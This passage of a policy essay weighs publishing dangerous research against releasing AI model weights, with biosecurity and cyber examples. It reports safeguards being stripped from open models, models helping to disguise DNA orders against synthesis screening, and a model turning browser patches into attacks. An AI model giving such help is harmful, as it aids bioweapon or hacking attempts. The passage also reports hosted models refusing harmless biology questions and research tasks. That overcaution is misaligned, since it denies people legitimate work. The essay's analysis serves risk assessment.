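Benefits are just as hard to list. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes an informal test with one question about a technique that helps laboratories find infections in patients' samples. The hosted model Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Several open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist scored the two best reports at 85%. One of those, from DeepSeek, cost five cents. A single question is weak evidence about which models are better, but a committee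 deciding whether to release DeepSeek's weights is unlikely to have thought of this benefit.

The breadth of a general model makes a review less reliable, which favours caution, but it also means that withholding the model prevents more harmless uses. In 2012 the journals could have held back a list of mutations and printed everything else. A developer that withholds a whole model because it might help with one kind of weapon also keeps it from everyone who would have used it harmlessly. Hosting the model allows many of those uses, but a host's safeguards can also block legitimate work, as with the refused question.

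### What happens to a file after release

The text of Fouchier's paper has not changed since 2012. By contrast, Gopal and colleagues report that people published versions of a smaller Llama 2 model without its safeguards within two days of the model's release.

People can also connect a model to tools that its developer never tested. Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to control a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The model wrote the robot's instructions for a common DNA procedure, while a human assistant loaded the materials and passed any error messages back to the model. The model succeeded in all three experiments. Such equipment can replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked, though someone still has to buy it, set it up and supply it.

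A paper's reader can run only as many experiments as time and equipment allow, while someone with a model's weights and enough money for computers can run thousands of copies at once. Running many copies helps most when a computer can easily check each attempt, such as when finding software flaws, and least when each attempt takes days of laboratory work.

A review of a model can therefore go out of date within months, even if it was correct at release. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. The post proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial's results were bad, the developer would tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. The post acknowledges that this works only where a developer can reverse a release to some degree, which rules out open weights.

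An open-weight developer could instead look at trials of closed models with similar abilities. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four months, so there might be time to run such a trial before an open model of equal ability is ready. It would have to be much quicker than the Active Site trial, which ended in August 2025 and was not published until the following February. It would also need to include fine-tuned models and the tools people are likely to add.

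A paper's uses can change too, now that AI systems can turn a description into a working program. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI systems could rebuild functions of three biological AI tools. Each system worked without internet access and received the original training data, 12 hours on one chip, and either the full paper or only its abstract.

The systems closely matched the simplest tool, which designs molecules, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. Attempts to rebuild a well-known protein-design tool cost about $19 on average. Claude Opus 5 matched that tool's original score using only the paper's abstract, and the open-weight Kimi K3 came within 3% of it on its best attempt with the full paper. No system clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. One system appeared to succeed because it returned copies of known protein structures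 instead of training a model to design new ones.

These results are limited because each score covers only one function of a tool, and some systems may have seen the two public tools' code during training. The researchers also supplied the training data, which an outsider might not be able to get. Even so, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that reconstruction from limited public information could undermine safeguards on closed biological tools. A developer who publishes the methods for a small specialised model but withholds the weights may only briefly delay others from rebuilding it. The weights of a frontier model are much harder to replace, because training one takes far more than $19 and a single chip.

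### Checking claims without the weights

Scientists need to know how an experiment was done to repeat it, which was one of the best arguments against redacting the flu papers. Many claims about a model concern what it can do, and outsiders can check those by giving it tasks. Liu and colleagues did this without the weights when they compared hosted models from three companies with human experts.

A host's safeguards can interfere with such tests, because testers can't judge a model's ability from a refusal. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5 but couldn't because it refused the work. A developer can solve this by giving trusted testers a version without the filters, like the one participants had in the laboratory trial.

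Hosted models also change without notice. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology questions that the organisation regularly puts to many models. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. A test from October would already be misleading, and nobody outside the company could rerun it on the old version. With downloaded weights, a researcher can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later.

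Researchers need the weights to check some claims, such as the claim that a safeguard will survive fine-tuning. Checking others takes more than the weights. Muthupandiyan and colleagues could not establish whether the open-weight systems had memorised the tools' code, because they did not have those systems' training data. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that AI researchers often leave out the models, data or code that others would need to replicate their work easily.

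The need to check results is therefore a weaker reason to release weights than to publish a scientific method, as long as outsiders can test the hosted model thoroughly. A company that admits only friendly testers, or forbids testers to publish unfavorable results, can't use this argument to justify withholding the weights.

### When publication helps defenders

People who favour publishing a dangerous discovery often argue that defenders need it as much as attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when this is true. They considered only how publication affects misuse, not benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress.

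How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they can understand and use the knowledge, and whether they would have obtained it anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

Defenders benefit from knowledge if it is new to them and they can use it, but they also need a defence that works, which someone has to develop and everyone at risk then has to adopt. If no good defence exists, a discovery can be valuable to attackers and almost worthless to defenders, just as a design for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

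Probably few people had enough skill in virology to use the ferret papers but still needed them. Far more people can run an open-weight model but could not afford to train one, though most of them would not know how to use it to cause serious harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question directly addresses a problem with judging releases by their marginal risk, which is that each release makes the next look harmless. It is less useful to a developer whose rivals will publish regardless, because choosing a good rule for the field does not make the others follow it.

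They also thought that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. The company can usually fix the flaw, but many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot simply stop trusting familiar voices. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it.

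Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They wrote when GPT-2 was the main example. Since then, models have become good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair. But reporting a flaw lets the company fix one problem, while releasing such a model lets attackers and defenders keep finding new ones, and the advantage goes to whoever acts on them faster.

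### Vaccines, patches and DNA orders

Three defences show how much depends on who has to act, and how quickly.

| | Vaccine | Software patch | DNA synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders can learn from publication | Which threat to prepare for, and sometimes how to design the vaccine | Which flaw to repair | Which sequences or kinds of order to watch for |
| Who has to act | Manufacturers, health services and the public | The software's maker, then its users | DNA manufacturers |
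| Usual delay | Months or years | Days or weeks, longer for neglected systems | Time to update the screening and persuade each manufacturer to use it |
| Main weakness | Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against | Many people install updates late | Some orders may go unscreened, and a customer may disguise an order |

Gopal and colleagues point out that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. Publishing data on a dangerous virus therefore helps most if it leads someone to prepare a vaccine before an outbreak.

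Software patches come closest to justifying prompt publication, because the maker can often write one within weeks and send it to millions of computers automatically. Those computers are then protected from the published flaw. But this advantage is shrinking. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's patches into attacks before users had received them.

DNA synthesis screening works at an earlier stage. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and they may question the customer or refuse the order if they find a match. The check works whether the customer learned what to order from a journal, a hosted model or a set of weights. It does not need the knowledge to be secret, so it is especially valuable for publications that nobody can take back.

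Customers can try to disguise an order. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could help them do this. It was the hardest of the three tasks for the models, probably because no published method existed. Every model tested still scored above the typical expert, though some refused so often that their scores are uncertain. The companies will have to keep improving their software, as they did before *Science* published the study of redesigned proteins in 2025.

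Screening also works only if suppliers do it. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from that year in favour of making screening and record-keeping mandatory. Such a requirement would be a sensible response to the publication of papers or weights, since it would add little to the cost of ordinary research and persuading a limited number of companies is easier than vaccinating the public. But it would not stop a model from helping with hacking or fraud.

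### The case that physical barriers still hold

Many scientists doubt that weights deserve special treatment. A model's information about viruses comes mostly from texts that people could already read, so they see its weights as ordinary information in a more convenient form. An attacker would still need materials, equipment, money and skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts. The laboratory trial supports this view, since about 94% of its participants failed to complete the core tasks despite having a stocked laboratory and eight weeks.

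Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills, so it is unwise to count on inexperience to stop attackers.

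The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few could complete the whole sequence, so combining the basic skills may be much harder than learning each one separately. Outsiders also have trouble judging the claim about the simplest route, because describing that route in detail would be irresponsible.

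Better planning can raise the risk even when physical barriers stop most attempts. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon, and only 1% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. If 5% of them can produce such a plan without a model and 17% can with one, the model more than triples the expected number of successes, from 0.5 to 1.7, although the barrier keeps both numbers low. The percentages are borrowed from the computer study for illustration, and a good test score is much easier to achieve than a workable plan. A model might also help only people who would fail in the laboratory anyway, in which case the number of successes would hardly change.

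The argument from physical barriers is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that novices will make pandemic viruses with 2025 models. It is much weaker for models that can guide a robot or correct their users' mistakes, and it does not apply to computer crime. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 to attack a browser needs no laboratory, and the model can write the attack.
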